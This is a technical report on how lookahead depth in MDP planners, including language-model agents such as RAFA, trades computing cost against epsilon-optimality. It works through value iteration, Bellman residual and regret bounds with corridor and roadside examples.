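# Epsilon-Optimality of Lookahead Planners: How Search Depth Trades Against Computing Cost

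## Planning by looking ahead: the basic model

A lookahead planner is a program that chooses its next action by simulating possible actions in a model of its environment for a limited number of steps and comparing the results. Chess engines and many industrial controllers work this way, and researchers now run similar searches with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The number of simulated steps is the lookahead depth, H. A deeper search usually finds better actions but takes more computing.

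In *A Principled Framework for Knowledge-enhanced Large Language Model*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) design a language-model agent that queries a knowledge base repeatedly until it has enough material to answer a question. They write that standard planning methods such as value iteration, tree search and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can usually get within a small margin epsilon of the best possible planner if they look far enough ahead. Lengthening the lookahead is then "essentially about trading inference cost/latency with accuracy". This claim is plausible, but it comes without rates. The accuracy gained from extra depth and the computation it requires depend on the method and the environment, and working them out takes a precise model of the planner's task.

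### Markov decision processes

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes an agent making a sequence of choices in an environment that may respond at random. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward $r(s,a)$ is the number the agent receives for taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 throughout this report.

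The last part of the model is the discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma), a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates its effect with three cells in a row and a reward of 1 for stepping off one end. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the best action is worth 1 in the cell beside the exit, 0.9 one cell back and 0.81 two cells back. At $\gamma = 0$ only the cell beside the exit has any value. At $\gamma = 1$ an agent in the middle cell loses nothing by delaying, since it can collect the same reward later. Discounting also keeps totals finite. If each reward is at most 1, the discounted total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

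A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value in state $s$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the rule forever:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots \,\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the action taken in $s$ itself, $r_1$ the reward one step later, and so on.

The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy achieves from $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the corresponding action value.

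These definitions involve infinitely many future steps. The Bellman optimality equation reduces them to one. In words: the optimal value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average optimal value of the next state, for whichever action makes that sum largest. In symbols:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

The bracketed expression is $Q^*(s,a)$. Only $V^*$ satisfies the equation in every state, so a solution gives the optimal values. Choosing the action with the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ in each state is optimal.

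The formalism also applies to problems very different from grids. For the agent of Wang and colleagues, a state consists of the user's question, the reasoning so far and whatever the knowledge base last returned. In each action, the agent selects the useful part of that material and writes the next query. The reward is a score from 0 to 1 for how sufficient the material is for an answer. The result of a query depends on the contents of the knowledge base, which Wang and colleagues denote by $\theta$ (theta). Theta is an environment parameter, a label that identifies one transition-and-reward model in a family of possible environments.

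### A running example

For example, an agent at a starting point has two actions, Left and Right, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Left gives an immediate reward of 0.4 and nothing after that. Right gives no immediate reward and leads into a corridor of five cells, where either action moves the agent one cell forward. Moves through the corridor give no reward, and the step out of cell 5 gives a reward of 1. That reward comes on the sixth step, so Right is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ at the start. Right is better by about 0.19, but only a planner that simulates all six steps will reach the reward that makes it better.

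### Value iteration

Value iteration is the textbook way to solve the Bellman equation for an MDP whose probabilities and rewards are all on file. It starts from a guess $V_0$, usually zero in every state, and computes a better estimate by putting the guess into the right-hand side:

$$Q_k(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} V_k(s')\, P(s' \mid s,a), \qquad V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a Q_k(s,a)$$

Each such computation for a single state is called a backup, and a round of backups over all states is called a sweep. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge to $V^*$. Starting from zero, the estimates in the running example change as follows.

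| Sweeps | Start | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Best action at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Left |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | Left |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | Left |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | Left |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 | Right |

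Each sweep carries the reward of 1 back one cell and reduces its value by 10%. Nothing changes at the starting cell for five sweeps, and then the recommended action there flips. A planner that stopped after the third sweep because the starting cell's value had settled would have chosen the wrong action.

### Backups and search trees

Value iteration does not look much like looking ahead, since it fills in a table. But write out two sweeps in full and a tree appears:

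$$V_2(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} \left[ r(s',a') + \gamma \sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s',a')\, V_0(s'') \right] \right]$$

The state $s$ is the root of the tree. It has a branch for each action, and each of these splits again for each possible next state. The same branching repeats from every next state down to the leaves, which take their values from the original guess $V_0$. The planner evaluates the tree upwards from the leaves, averaging over next states and taking the maximum over actions. H sweeps from $V_0$ therefore give the root the same value as an H-step search with $V_0$ at the leaves. The lecture notes *Online Planning*, from a course on the theory of reinforcement learning, present this as a three-line recursive function that computes the depth-k values of a state by calling itself at depth k−1 on every successor, and returns zeros at depth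 0.

A policy that acts on the values left by k sweeps looks k+1 steps ahead, because choosing an action looks one step further. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) shows that the first action of the best H-step plan is also the best one-step choice against values that have been backed up H−1 times. In the corridor, five sweeps give cell 1 a value of 0.66. Comparing 0.4 with 0.9 × 0.66 ≈ 0.59 at the start then favours Right, so the policy is looking six steps ahead.

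The two procedures give the same answer but require different amounts of computation. A sweep visits every state once, including states the agent could never reach. A tree covers only the states the agent can reach from the root within H steps, but in its plain form it recomputes a state every time a path arrives there. In the corridor, where both actions have the same effect, a six-step tree contains cell 5 sixteen times.

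The simplest choice for the leaf values is zero. AlphaZero, the program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, instead uses a neural network's estimate of the final outcome, as Murphy describes. Deeper search compensates for imperfect leaf values, and would be unnecessary if they were perfect. For example, with the exact value of 0.66 at cell 1, a one-step lookahead picks Right.

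### Plan, act, plan again

In receding-horizon planning, the agent searches H steps ahead from its current state, takes only the first action of the resulting plan, observes the state it actually reaches, and searches H steps ahead again from there. Murphy notes that the chosen action fits the present state, whereas a policy learned in advance would have to generalise to it, but that searching at every step can be slow. Wang and colleagues' agent works the same way. The language model simulates several rounds of queries and replies, the agent sends only the first query of the best simulated sequence to the real knowledge base, and the real reply goes into the next round of planning.

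Replanning corrects some short-sighted choices but not all. A planner with H = 5 that starts in cell 1 finds the reward of 1, which is exactly five steps away. At the start, the same planner takes Left and can no longer replan in the corridor.

In a set of lecture slides, Szepesvari (2024) sorts planning problems by whether planning happens offline or online and whether the MDP is given as tables or as a simulator. An offline planner computes a complete policy before the agent moves, and value iteration is the standard example. An online planner receives only the current state and returns one action for it. Tree search and MCTS usually run online, inside the receding-horizon loop. An agent that calls an online planner in every state is following a policy, even though the planner never writes one down. *Online Planning* defines the planner's quality as the quality of this induced policy, so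 the same measure applies to value iteration, tree search and MCTS.

The main reason to plan online is the size of the state space. A table of transition probabilities for S states and A actions has $S^2A$ entries, and according to *Online Planning*, any offline algorithm that works from such a table needs at least on the order of $S^2A$ computation to guarantee a near-optimal policy. With a million states and ten actions, the table has $10^{13}$ entries. Adding detail to the state, such as one more sensor on a robot or one more sentence in a reasoning trace, multiplies the number of states.

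A planner can use a simulator instead of explicit tables of probabilities and rewards. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) calls this a generative model, a procedure that takes any state and action and returns the reward and one next state, drawn at random with the right probabilities. It provides less information than the tables, because the planner can only estimate probabilities from repeated draws. It still provides more than ordinary experience, because the planner can go back to the same state and try another action, which an agent in the real world mostly cannot do. Some simulators accept any state, some accept only states they have already output, and the most restrictive can only step forward or reset to the starting state. A tree search that samples several futures from one node must at least be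 able to return to that node.

The planner here has only its model to predict which states its actions will lead to. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) uses "look-ahead" for a different problem, in which the agent observes, before acting, which states each possible action sequence will actually reach.

### Counting the cost

Theorists count model calls, each of which requests one reward and one next state from the generative model. This count doesn't depend on hardware, and it lets them prove lower bounds. In the running example, building a complete six-step tree takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 calls. Value iteration reads from tables instead of calling the model. Each sweep evaluates both actions in seven states (the start, the five cells and the end), so six sweeps evaluate 84 state-action pairs.

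In work on MCTS, computation is measured in simulations. One simulation is a single pass from the root down through the tree and back up, updating the statistics of the actions along the way. A simulation that goes ten steps deep makes about ten model calls, so the number of model calls is roughly the number of simulations times their average depth. The number of simulations is also a poor guide to running time, which matters to a robot or a waiting user. Each pass uses the results of earlier ones to decide where to go, which makes MCTS, in Murphy's description, inherently serial, so extra processors help it less than they would help a method whose samples are independent.

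For planners built on language models, the natural unit for measuring compute is the token, the fragment of text that a model reads or writes in one step. In the design of Wang and colleagues, the language model proposes the actions, acts as the knowledge base that answers them, and scores the results, so each further step of lookahead requires more text in all three roles. Published budgets are rarely given in tokens, though. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists typical settings of 16 to 128 rollouts (its word for simulations) at depths of 8 to 20 for mathematics, and depths of 3 to 5 for questions that require retrieving documents. The survey calls for a standard way of reporting compute. Such a standard is needed because a node can be a single reasoning step in one system, several sentences in another, and a complete solution that the next node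 rewrites in a third. Depth 8 in one system can therefore require far more text, and far more money, than depth 8 in another.

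## What it means for a planner to be epsilon-optimal

Epsilon is the amount by which a planner may fall short of the best possible one. Theorists measure this shortfall in three ways. A planner with an epsilon of zero is perfect under all three, but the choice of measure matters a lot when epsilon is above zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, a planner with an epsilon of 0.01 loses at most 0.01 of value under one measure and can lose as much as 2 under another.

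### A family of environments

The environment parameter $\theta$ ranges over a family of environments, $\Theta$. In the corridor example, $\theta$ could be two numbers, the reward for Left and the number of cells, so the original version is $\theta = (0.4, 5)$. In Wang and colleagues' design, the knowledge base can determine the score for a result as well as the reply to a query. Transitions and rewards depend on $\theta$, so the values also depend on it and are written $V_\theta^\pi$.

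A planner takes $\theta$ and returns a policy. The optimal planner, $\mathrm{PL}^*$, returns the best policy for each $\theta$. Given $(0.4, 5)$, it goes Right at the start because 0.59 is greater than 0.4, and given $(0.7, 5)$, it goes Left. Nobody can run $\mathrm{PL}^*$ on a large problem, but it is the standard for judging the planners that people can run.

Definition 4.4 of Wang and colleagues compares a policy $\pi$ with that standard. Under a given $\theta$, the policy is epsilon-optimal if this inequality holds with high probability:

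$$\max_s \left[ V_\theta^{\mathrm{PL}^*(\theta)}(s) - V_\theta^{\pi}(s) \right] \le \epsilon$$

The left-hand side is the value gap. Because it is a maximum over starting states, the policy has to do well even from the worst one. In the corridor, a planner with H = 5 acts optimally in six of the seven states and loses 0.19 in the start state, so its value gap is 0.19. Its average loss over the seven states is below 0.03, which obscures its error in the only decision that matters.

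### Judging one action at a time

An online planner is convenient to judge one action at a time. The action gap of $a$ in state $s$ is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, the value an agent loses by taking $a$ once and acting optimally afterward. *Online Planning* calls a policy "ε-optimizing" if the action it chooses in each state has a gap of at most ε (on average, if the policy picks its actions at random).

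A small value gap guarantees small action gaps. The value of $\pi$ in $s$ is $Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))$, which cannot exceed $Q^*(s,\pi(s))$, so the action gap is never larger than the value lost in that state. The converse is more expensive. Suppose every action that $\pi$ chooses has a gap of at most epsilon. The loss in state $s$ splits into the loss from this action and the loss from all later ones:

$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) = \left[ V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi(s)) \right] + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s)) \left[ V^*(s') - V^\pi(s') \right]$$

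The first bracket is at most epsilon. Let $\Delta$ be the largest loss in any state. The sum is an average of losses, so it is at most $\Delta$, and in the worst state the equation gives $\Delta \le \epsilon + \gamma\Delta$. Rearranging gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound is exact when an agent makes the same mistake at every step. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one that gives a reward of 0.51 at every press and one that gives 0.50. A policy that always presses the second has an action gap of 0.01 and loses 0.01 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. In the corridor, the planner with H = 5 has an action gap of 0.19 at the start, so the bound allows a loss of 1.9, but the agent loses only 0.19 because it can make that mistake only once.

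### The Bellman residual

The value gap and the action gap share a practical defect: both contain $V^*$, which the planner doesn't know. The Bellman residual avoids this. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Reason for Future, Act for Now*, present RAFA, the language-model agent from which Wang and colleagues took most of their analysis. The first version of the paper, from October 2023, used the value gap. A later revision replaced it, in Definition 5.1, with a condition on the planner's own table of action values $Q$. With $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$, and a policy that picks the action with the largest $Q$ in each state, the condition is

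$$\max_{s,a} \left| Q(s,a) - r(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right| \le \epsilon .$$

The left-hand side is the largest change that one more sweep of value iteration would make to the table. Anyone with the table and the model can compute it.

Turning a residual into a loss takes two steps. In the first, let $D$ be the largest difference between $Q$ and $Q^*$. The table differs from its own next sweep by at most epsilon, and a sweep shrinks the distance to $Q^*$ by the factor $\gamma$, so $D \le \epsilon + \gamma D$. Hence $D \le \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and $V^*$ exceeds $V$ by no more than that. The second step compares $V$ with what the policy really earns. In each state, $V(s)$ is at most epsilon above the reward for the chosen action plus the discounted average of $V$ at the next state. The true value $V^\pi$ satisfies the same relation with no epsilon. Subtracting one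 from the other, the largest excess of $V$ over $V^\pi$ is at most epsilon plus $\gamma$ times itself, which again gives $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Adding the two steps:

$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor of 2 arises because a table can be too low about the good option and too high about the bad one. Take a single irrevocable choice between a stream that gives a reward of 0.50 at every step and one that gives 0.52, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Their values are 5.0 and 5.2. A table that lists both as 5.1 has residuals of size 0.01, since 5.1 − 0.50 − 0.9 × 5.1 = 0.01 and the other stream gives −0.01. The two options tie, so the policy may take the worse stream and lose 0.2, which is 2 × 0.01/0.1. Value iteration that starts from zero can't produce this combination of errors when no reward is negative. Its estimates never fall between iterations, so they never exceed the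 policy's true value, and the second step contributes nothing.

The residual can also be large when the actual loss is small. After five sweeps in the corridor, the table still gives Right a value of 0 at the start, and the sixth sweep raises it to 0.59. The residual is therefore 0.59 and the bound is 11.8, although no policy in this problem can lose more than 10. The actual loss is 0.19, and after one more sweep the residual is zero.

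How one converts a residual into a loss bound also matters. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee start from the error of the value table. If the table is within $\eta$ of $V^*$ in every state, the policy that acts greedily on it loses at most $2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$. (*Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023), a chapter of online notes, states the same inequality for problems that minimise cost.) Since $\eta$ is unknown in practice, Singh and Yee suggest replacing it with the residual divided by $1-\gamma$. The resulting bound is valid but divides by $1-\gamma$ twice. For a residual of 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$, it allows a loss of 198, although the largest possible total is 100, while the direct proof above gives 2. The paper refers readers to Williams and Baird (1993) for tighter bounds of this kind.

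### What an epsilon of 0.01 is worth

The table shows the largest loss of value that each definition permits when epsilon is 0.01.

| What epsilon limits | Largest loss | At γ = 0.9 | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap | ε | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Action gap | ε/(1−γ) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Bellman residual | 2ε/(1−γ) | 0.2 | 2 |

Whether a loss of 1 is large depends on the task. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, the best possible total at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 100, so a loss of 1 is one per cent of it. The loss from an action gap of 0.01 is one per cent of the maximum at any discount factor, because both are proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. In a task like the corridor, where the only reward is a single prize of 1, a loss of 1 is the whole prize.

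Epsilon is a quantity of reward, so interpreting it requires knowing the reward scale. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes a policy's epsilon 100 times as large without changing its actions. Adding 1 to every reward leaves epsilon unchanged but increases the total, so the same shortfall looks smaller as a percentage. For the agent of Wang and colleagues at $\gamma = 0.9$, a value gap of 0.5 could mean that its sufficiency score is 0.05 too low at every step or 0.5 too low once, a difference that would probably matter to a user who wants a correct answer.

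Singh and Yee warn that in tasks whose only purpose is to reach a goal, strong discounting can give a policy that never arrives almost the same value as one that does. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that is more than 45 steps away is worth less than 0.009. A planner can therefore meet a guarantee that its value gap is below 0.01 while standing still forever in every state that far from the goal. Singh and Yee advise choosing the reward sizes and the discount factor with this in mind before relying on any bound.

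### Planners that sometimes fail

Many planners estimate averages by drawing random samples, and an unlucky draw can produce a terrible choice, so their guarantees must allow for some probability of failure, $\zeta$ (zeta). Definition 4.4 uses the phrase "with high probability" without giving a number.

The expected loss from failures depends on how often the planner can fail. Suppose it draws its samples once and returns a complete policy, which is within epsilon of optimal with probability $1-\zeta$. If it fails, the loss is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible total discounted reward, so the expected loss is at most $\epsilon + \zeta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\zeta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, failures add at most 1 to the expected loss.

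An online planner draws new samples in every state it visits, and may fail in any of them. If in each state it picks an action with a gap of at most epsilon with probability at least $1-\zeta$, then according to *Online Planning* the loss is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon + 2\zeta \max_{s,a} |Q^*(s,a)|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof treats a rare large gap as a small average one and then applies the action-gap conversion. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor of 2 is unnecessary, because no single action can lose more than the largest $Q^*$, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Failures then add at most $\zeta/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the loss. For $\zeta = 0.01$, this bound is 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, where 100 is the largest possible loss. The argument relies on fresh samples at every call, and *Online Planning* warns against reusing them to reduce simulation.

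Actual results can come close to these figures. Suppose an agent on a ledge earns 1 for each safe step and nothing after its first wrong step. If it errs with probability 0.01 at each step, its value is about 9.1 out of a possible 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 50 out of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. In the second case, the agent loses about half the achievable value even though its action gap is zero in 99% of decisions. To keep the contribution of failures below 0.1, the bound requires a failure probability of one in a thousand at $\gamma = 0.9$ and one in a hundred thousand at $\gamma = 0.99$.

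Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, prove the matching result for undiscounted tasks that last a fixed number of steps, N. If the planner picks an action with a gap of $\delta$ or more with probability at most $\zeta$ in each state, it loses at most $N\delta + \zeta N(N+1)/2$. The second term adds up the rewards a failure can lose at each step, which are N at the first step, N−1 at the next, and so on down to one. With $\delta$ and $\zeta$ both at 0.01, the total is 0.65 for ten steps and 51.5 for a hundred. Conversely, they prove that if the value gap is at most $\delta$, the planner chooses actions with a gap of $\delta/\zeta$ or more at most a fraction $\zeta$ of the time. For example, a planner with a value gap of 0.01 chooses actions with a gap of 0.1 or more at most a tenth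 of the time in any state.

### One environment or every environment

A planner that ignores its model and always answers Right does no computation, yet it is optimal in the corridor with $\theta = (0.4, 5)$, where its epsilon is zero. With $\theta = (0.7, 5)$ it loses 0.11. A guarantee for a single known $\theta$ therefore shows almost nothing about planning, since some fixed answer always satisfies it. The interesting guarantee fixes the planner first and then covers every $\theta$ in the family.

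The worst loss of a planner that looks five steps ahead depends on which environments the family contains. If the family contains only $(0.7, 5)$, the planner is optimal. Adding $(0.4, 5)$ raises its worst loss to 0.19. If the family contains corridors of every length and every Left reward from 0 to 1, the worst case is a corridor of five cells with a Left reward barely above zero. The planner takes this small reward and gives up a prize worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

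Weisz and colleagues call a planner $\delta$-sound if the policy you get by calling it in every state is within $\delta$ of optimal in every environment of a given class. The environments in their proof differ in which starting action is best, and every other starting action is worse by at least 0.25. A planner that always returns the same action is perfect in one of these environments and poor in the rest, so a sound planner must call the simulator to find out which environment it is in. *Online Planning* gives a guarantee over a much wider class, with one planner that reaches any chosen accuracy in every discounted MDP whose rewards lie between 0 and 1.

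Definition 4.4 in Wang and colleagues (2023) applies to one policy under one $\theta$, while the original definition in Liu and colleagues (2023) applies to a planner and requires the value gap to stay below epsilon for all $\theta$ in $\Theta$. The regret analysis in both papers needs Liu and colleagues' stronger definition because the agent plans in its current estimate of the environment. That estimate changes as the agent learns, so the $\theta$ given to the planner can't be known in advance. The planning guarantee covers only the loss inside the estimated environment, and a separate term accounts for the difference from the real one.

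### What the two papers prove

Both papers prove bounds on regret, the total value an agent loses over T steps because its policy is not yet optimal. These bounds take the planning error as given. Theorem 4.5 of Wang and colleagues assumes that the reasoning algorithm is epsilon-optimal and concludes that regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ if epsilon shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, an agent that will act for 100 steps needs an epsilon of about 0.1, and one that will act for 10,000 steps needs 0.01. So an agent that will run for longer needs a more accurate planner, which has to look further ahead.

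The planning term in this bound, $\epsilon T$, is correct if the planner's value gap is always at most $\epsilon$. The definition guarantees this only with high probability, and the theorem has no term for the remaining cases. The theorem does contain a failure probability, but it applies to the learning step. If the planner returned a bad policy with a fixed probability $\zeta$, the missing term could be as large as $\zeta T/(1-\gamma)$, which grows in proportion to $T$ and would eventually dominate $\sqrt{T}$. The omission is repairable, but $\zeta$ would have to shrink along with $\epsilon$.

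The change of definition in RAFA also changes its bound. The planning term was $\epsilon T$ in the October 2023 version, which defined epsilon by the value gap, and became $\epsilon T/(1-\gamma)$ in the revision, which uses the Bellman residual. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the same epsilon makes the planning term 100 times as large in the revised version.

The one proof that a planner meets the condition is RAFA's Proposition 5.2. It covers truncated value iteration, which stops after a fixed number of sweeps. Each sweep shrinks the change from one table to the next by the factor $\gamma$, so enough sweeps bring the residual below any chosen epsilon. The proof assumes that every sweep covers all states and actions and computes exact averages from a known model. It also applies to a complete tree search, which computes the same root values.

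Neither paper proves such a result for the tree search it describes. That procedure is a beam search, which keeps only the few best of the actions that the language model proposes and scores at each step. Searching deeper can't recover a branch that has already been dropped. Suppose the beam keeps one branch, and the scorer gives zero to any state it can't evaluate. In the corridor, Left then scores 0.4 and Right scores 0 in the first round, so the search discards Right and returns Left whether the depth is 6 or 600. Liu and colleagues write, more carefully, that epsilon falls as breadth and depth both increase, while Wang and colleagues mention only the lookahead. But Liu and colleagues give no proof or rate, and their experiments on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, used a breadth of 1 or 2.

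The RAFA paper also leaves open whether any amount of search is enough for MCTS to satisfy Definition 5.1. In the version in the paper's appendix, each pass follows the child with the highest estimated value, with no bonus for trying neglected actions, so the search may never return to an action that the scorer underrates at the outset. Liu and colleagues state that MCTS and the other planners they list preserve the regret guarantee "as long as they satisfy a specific requirement of optimality", which is Definition 5.1.

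## How the gap shrinks as the planner looks further ahead

If a planner searches every branch to depth H and computes exact averages, each extra step of depth cuts its guaranteed worst loss by 10% at a discount factor of 0.9, and by 1% at 0.99. This is because each backup multiplies the bound on the error in the value estimates by the discount factor.

### One backup shrinks the error by gamma

If two value tables differ by at most D in every state, they differ by at most γD after each is backed up once. For a given state and action, the reward is the same in both calculations, so only the average value of the next state differs. Both averages use the same weights, so they differ by at most D, and discounting reduces this to γD. Taking the maximum over actions can't widen the difference, because the best action under one table changes in value by at most γD under the other.

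Now let one of the tables be V*. It solves the Bellman equation, so a backup leaves it unchanged, and the other table must move closer to it. After k backups from a starting guess $V_0$,

$$\max_s |V_k(s) - V^*(s)| \le \gamma^k \max_s |V_0(s) - V^*(s)| .$$

In the running example, the largest error of the all-zero table is 1, in cell 5. It is 0.90 after one sweep, in cell 4, and 0.66 after four sweeps, in cell 1. Over these four sweeps, the largest error shrinks as slowly as the inequality allows. After the fifth sweep, only the starting cell is wrong, by 0.19, and the sixth sweep removes that error.

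The argument also works without a table. Siddig, Song and Khademi (2021), in *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming*, apply it to problems with continuous decisions, such as how much water a network of hydroelectric plants should release in each period. "Rolling horizon" is the operations research term for receding-horizon planning, which control engineers call model predictive control.

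### From value errors to lost reward

An H-step planner picks its first action by comparing next-state values that have already had H−1 backups. If the leaf values are wrong by at most $\eta$, these next-state values are wrong by at most $\gamma^{H-1}\eta$. The inequality of Singh and Yee, from 1994, then applies: acting greedily on a table with error $e$ loses at most $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting gives the bound for receding-horizon planning:

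$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\eta .$$

The convergence of receding-horizon planning was already known when Singh and Yee showed how to convert value error to loss. Hernandez-Lerma and Lasserre (1990), in *Error bounds for rolling horizon policies in discrete-time Markov control processes*, give conditions under which the replanning policy's reward converges geometrically to the optimum as the horizon grows, at the same rate from every starting state. Geometric convergence means that each extra step multiplies the bound on the gap by a constant below 1, which is γ in the formula above.

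The bound cannot be improved for arbitrary leaf values. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent stands beside a road where each step earns a reward of 0.5 forever, so every stop is worth 5. At the roadside, Go earns 0.5 and moves the agent to the first stop, while Stay earns 0.095 and leaves it where it is. The roadside is also worth 5, and each Stay loses 0.405. Now suppose the planner searches to depth 2 with leaf values that are wrong by 0.25: 5.25 for the roadside and the first stop, and 4.75 for every later stop. Going at once scores 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 × 4.75 ≈ 4.80. Staying once and then going scores the same, 0.095 + 0.45 + 0.81 × 5.25, so the planner may choose Stay. The agent then faces the same tie at the next step, and if it always stays, it earns 0.95 instead of 5. The loss of 4.05 equals the bound. The same construction works at any depth H, with leaf values that are too high up to stop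 H−1 and too low from stop H onward.

The agent would have lost much less by carrying out its whole plan, which was to stay once and then go, because it would have lost 0.405 only once. The bound includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ because an agent that replans at every step can make the same mistake each time. An agent that finishes each H-step plan before making the next can lose at most $2\gamma^H\eta$ per plan. Its plans start H steps apart, so its total loss is at most $2\gamma^H\eta/(1-\gamma^H)$, which is 2.13 in the roadside example.

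*TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025), a paper on controllers that plan with a learned value function, states the bound for an "H-step lookahead policy" with this smaller factor. The bound is correct for agents that finish their plans, but it does not hold for agents that replan after every action, because the agent at the roadside loses 4.05, more than this bound allows.

### How deep for an epsilon of 0.1

With zero leaf values and rewards between 0 and 1, the leaf error can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. For an error of this size, the general bound on the loss first falls to 0.1 or below at a depth of 73 when γ = 0.9 and 1,215 when γ = 0.99.

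A planner that makes one long plan and carries it out needs less depth. Its H-step plan collects at least as much reward in H steps as the optimal policy would, so it can only lose reward after step H, which is worth at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. This bound falls below 0.1 at depth 44 when γ = 0.9 and at depth 688 when γ = 0.99.

It would be odd if replanning really needed 29 more steps than this, and with zero leaf values it doesn't. Siddig and colleagues prove that the replanning policy also loses at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$. Because no reward is negative, an extra step of search never lowers an estimate, so $V_H$ is at least $V_{H-1}$ in every state. The planner's chosen action therefore satisfies

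$$V_H(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V_{H-1}(s') \le r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V_H(s') .$$

If we keep applying the inequality to the $V_H$ on the right, the right-hand side becomes the policy's total reward in the limit. The policy therefore earns at least $V_H(s)$, which is within $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum. The roadside trap required leaf values that were too high for one state and too low for the next, but all-zero leaf values are never too high when no reward is negative.

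| Guarantee of a loss of at most 0.1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Replanning, leaf errors up to 1/(1−γ) in any pattern | 73 | 1,215 |
| One long plan, zero leaf values | 44 | 688 |
| Replanning, zero leaf values | 44 | 688 |

In the worst case, the planner does need all 44 steps. Suppose Right gives no reward for 43 steps and then a reward of 1 on every step after that, while Left gives a single tiny reward. A planner that looks 43 steps ahead doesn't reach the 1s, so it takes Left and loses about 0.108.

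*Stochastic Control up to a Hitting Time* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and colleagues, 2008) also gives identical bounds on the loss from replanning and the truncation error of the value estimate, in this case for agents that minimise costs until a system reaches a safe region. Siddig and colleagues' bound doubles if rewards can be either positive or negative. With rewards between −1 and 1, a planner at γ = 0.9 needs to look 51 steps ahead.

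The required depth grows slowly as epsilon shrinks and quickly as γ approaches 1. Reducing epsilon from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 22 steps at γ = 0.9, while raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the depth by almost 16. Siddig and colleagues call this growth "somewhat pathological", since planners use a short horizon to avoid solving long problems.

Liu and colleagues prove a formula for RAFA that gives the same numbers through the Bellman residual. Proposition 5.2 requires a horizon U of at least $1 + \lceil \log_\gamma(\epsilon/L) \rceil$, where L bounds the value function and ε is the residual. U is one more than the number of backups because it counts the all-zero starting table as a level. With L = 10 and γ = 0.9, a residual of 0.1 requires U = 45. By the general conversion, a value gap of 0.1 requires a residual of 0.005 and therefore U = 74, which is 73 backups, as in the first row of the table.

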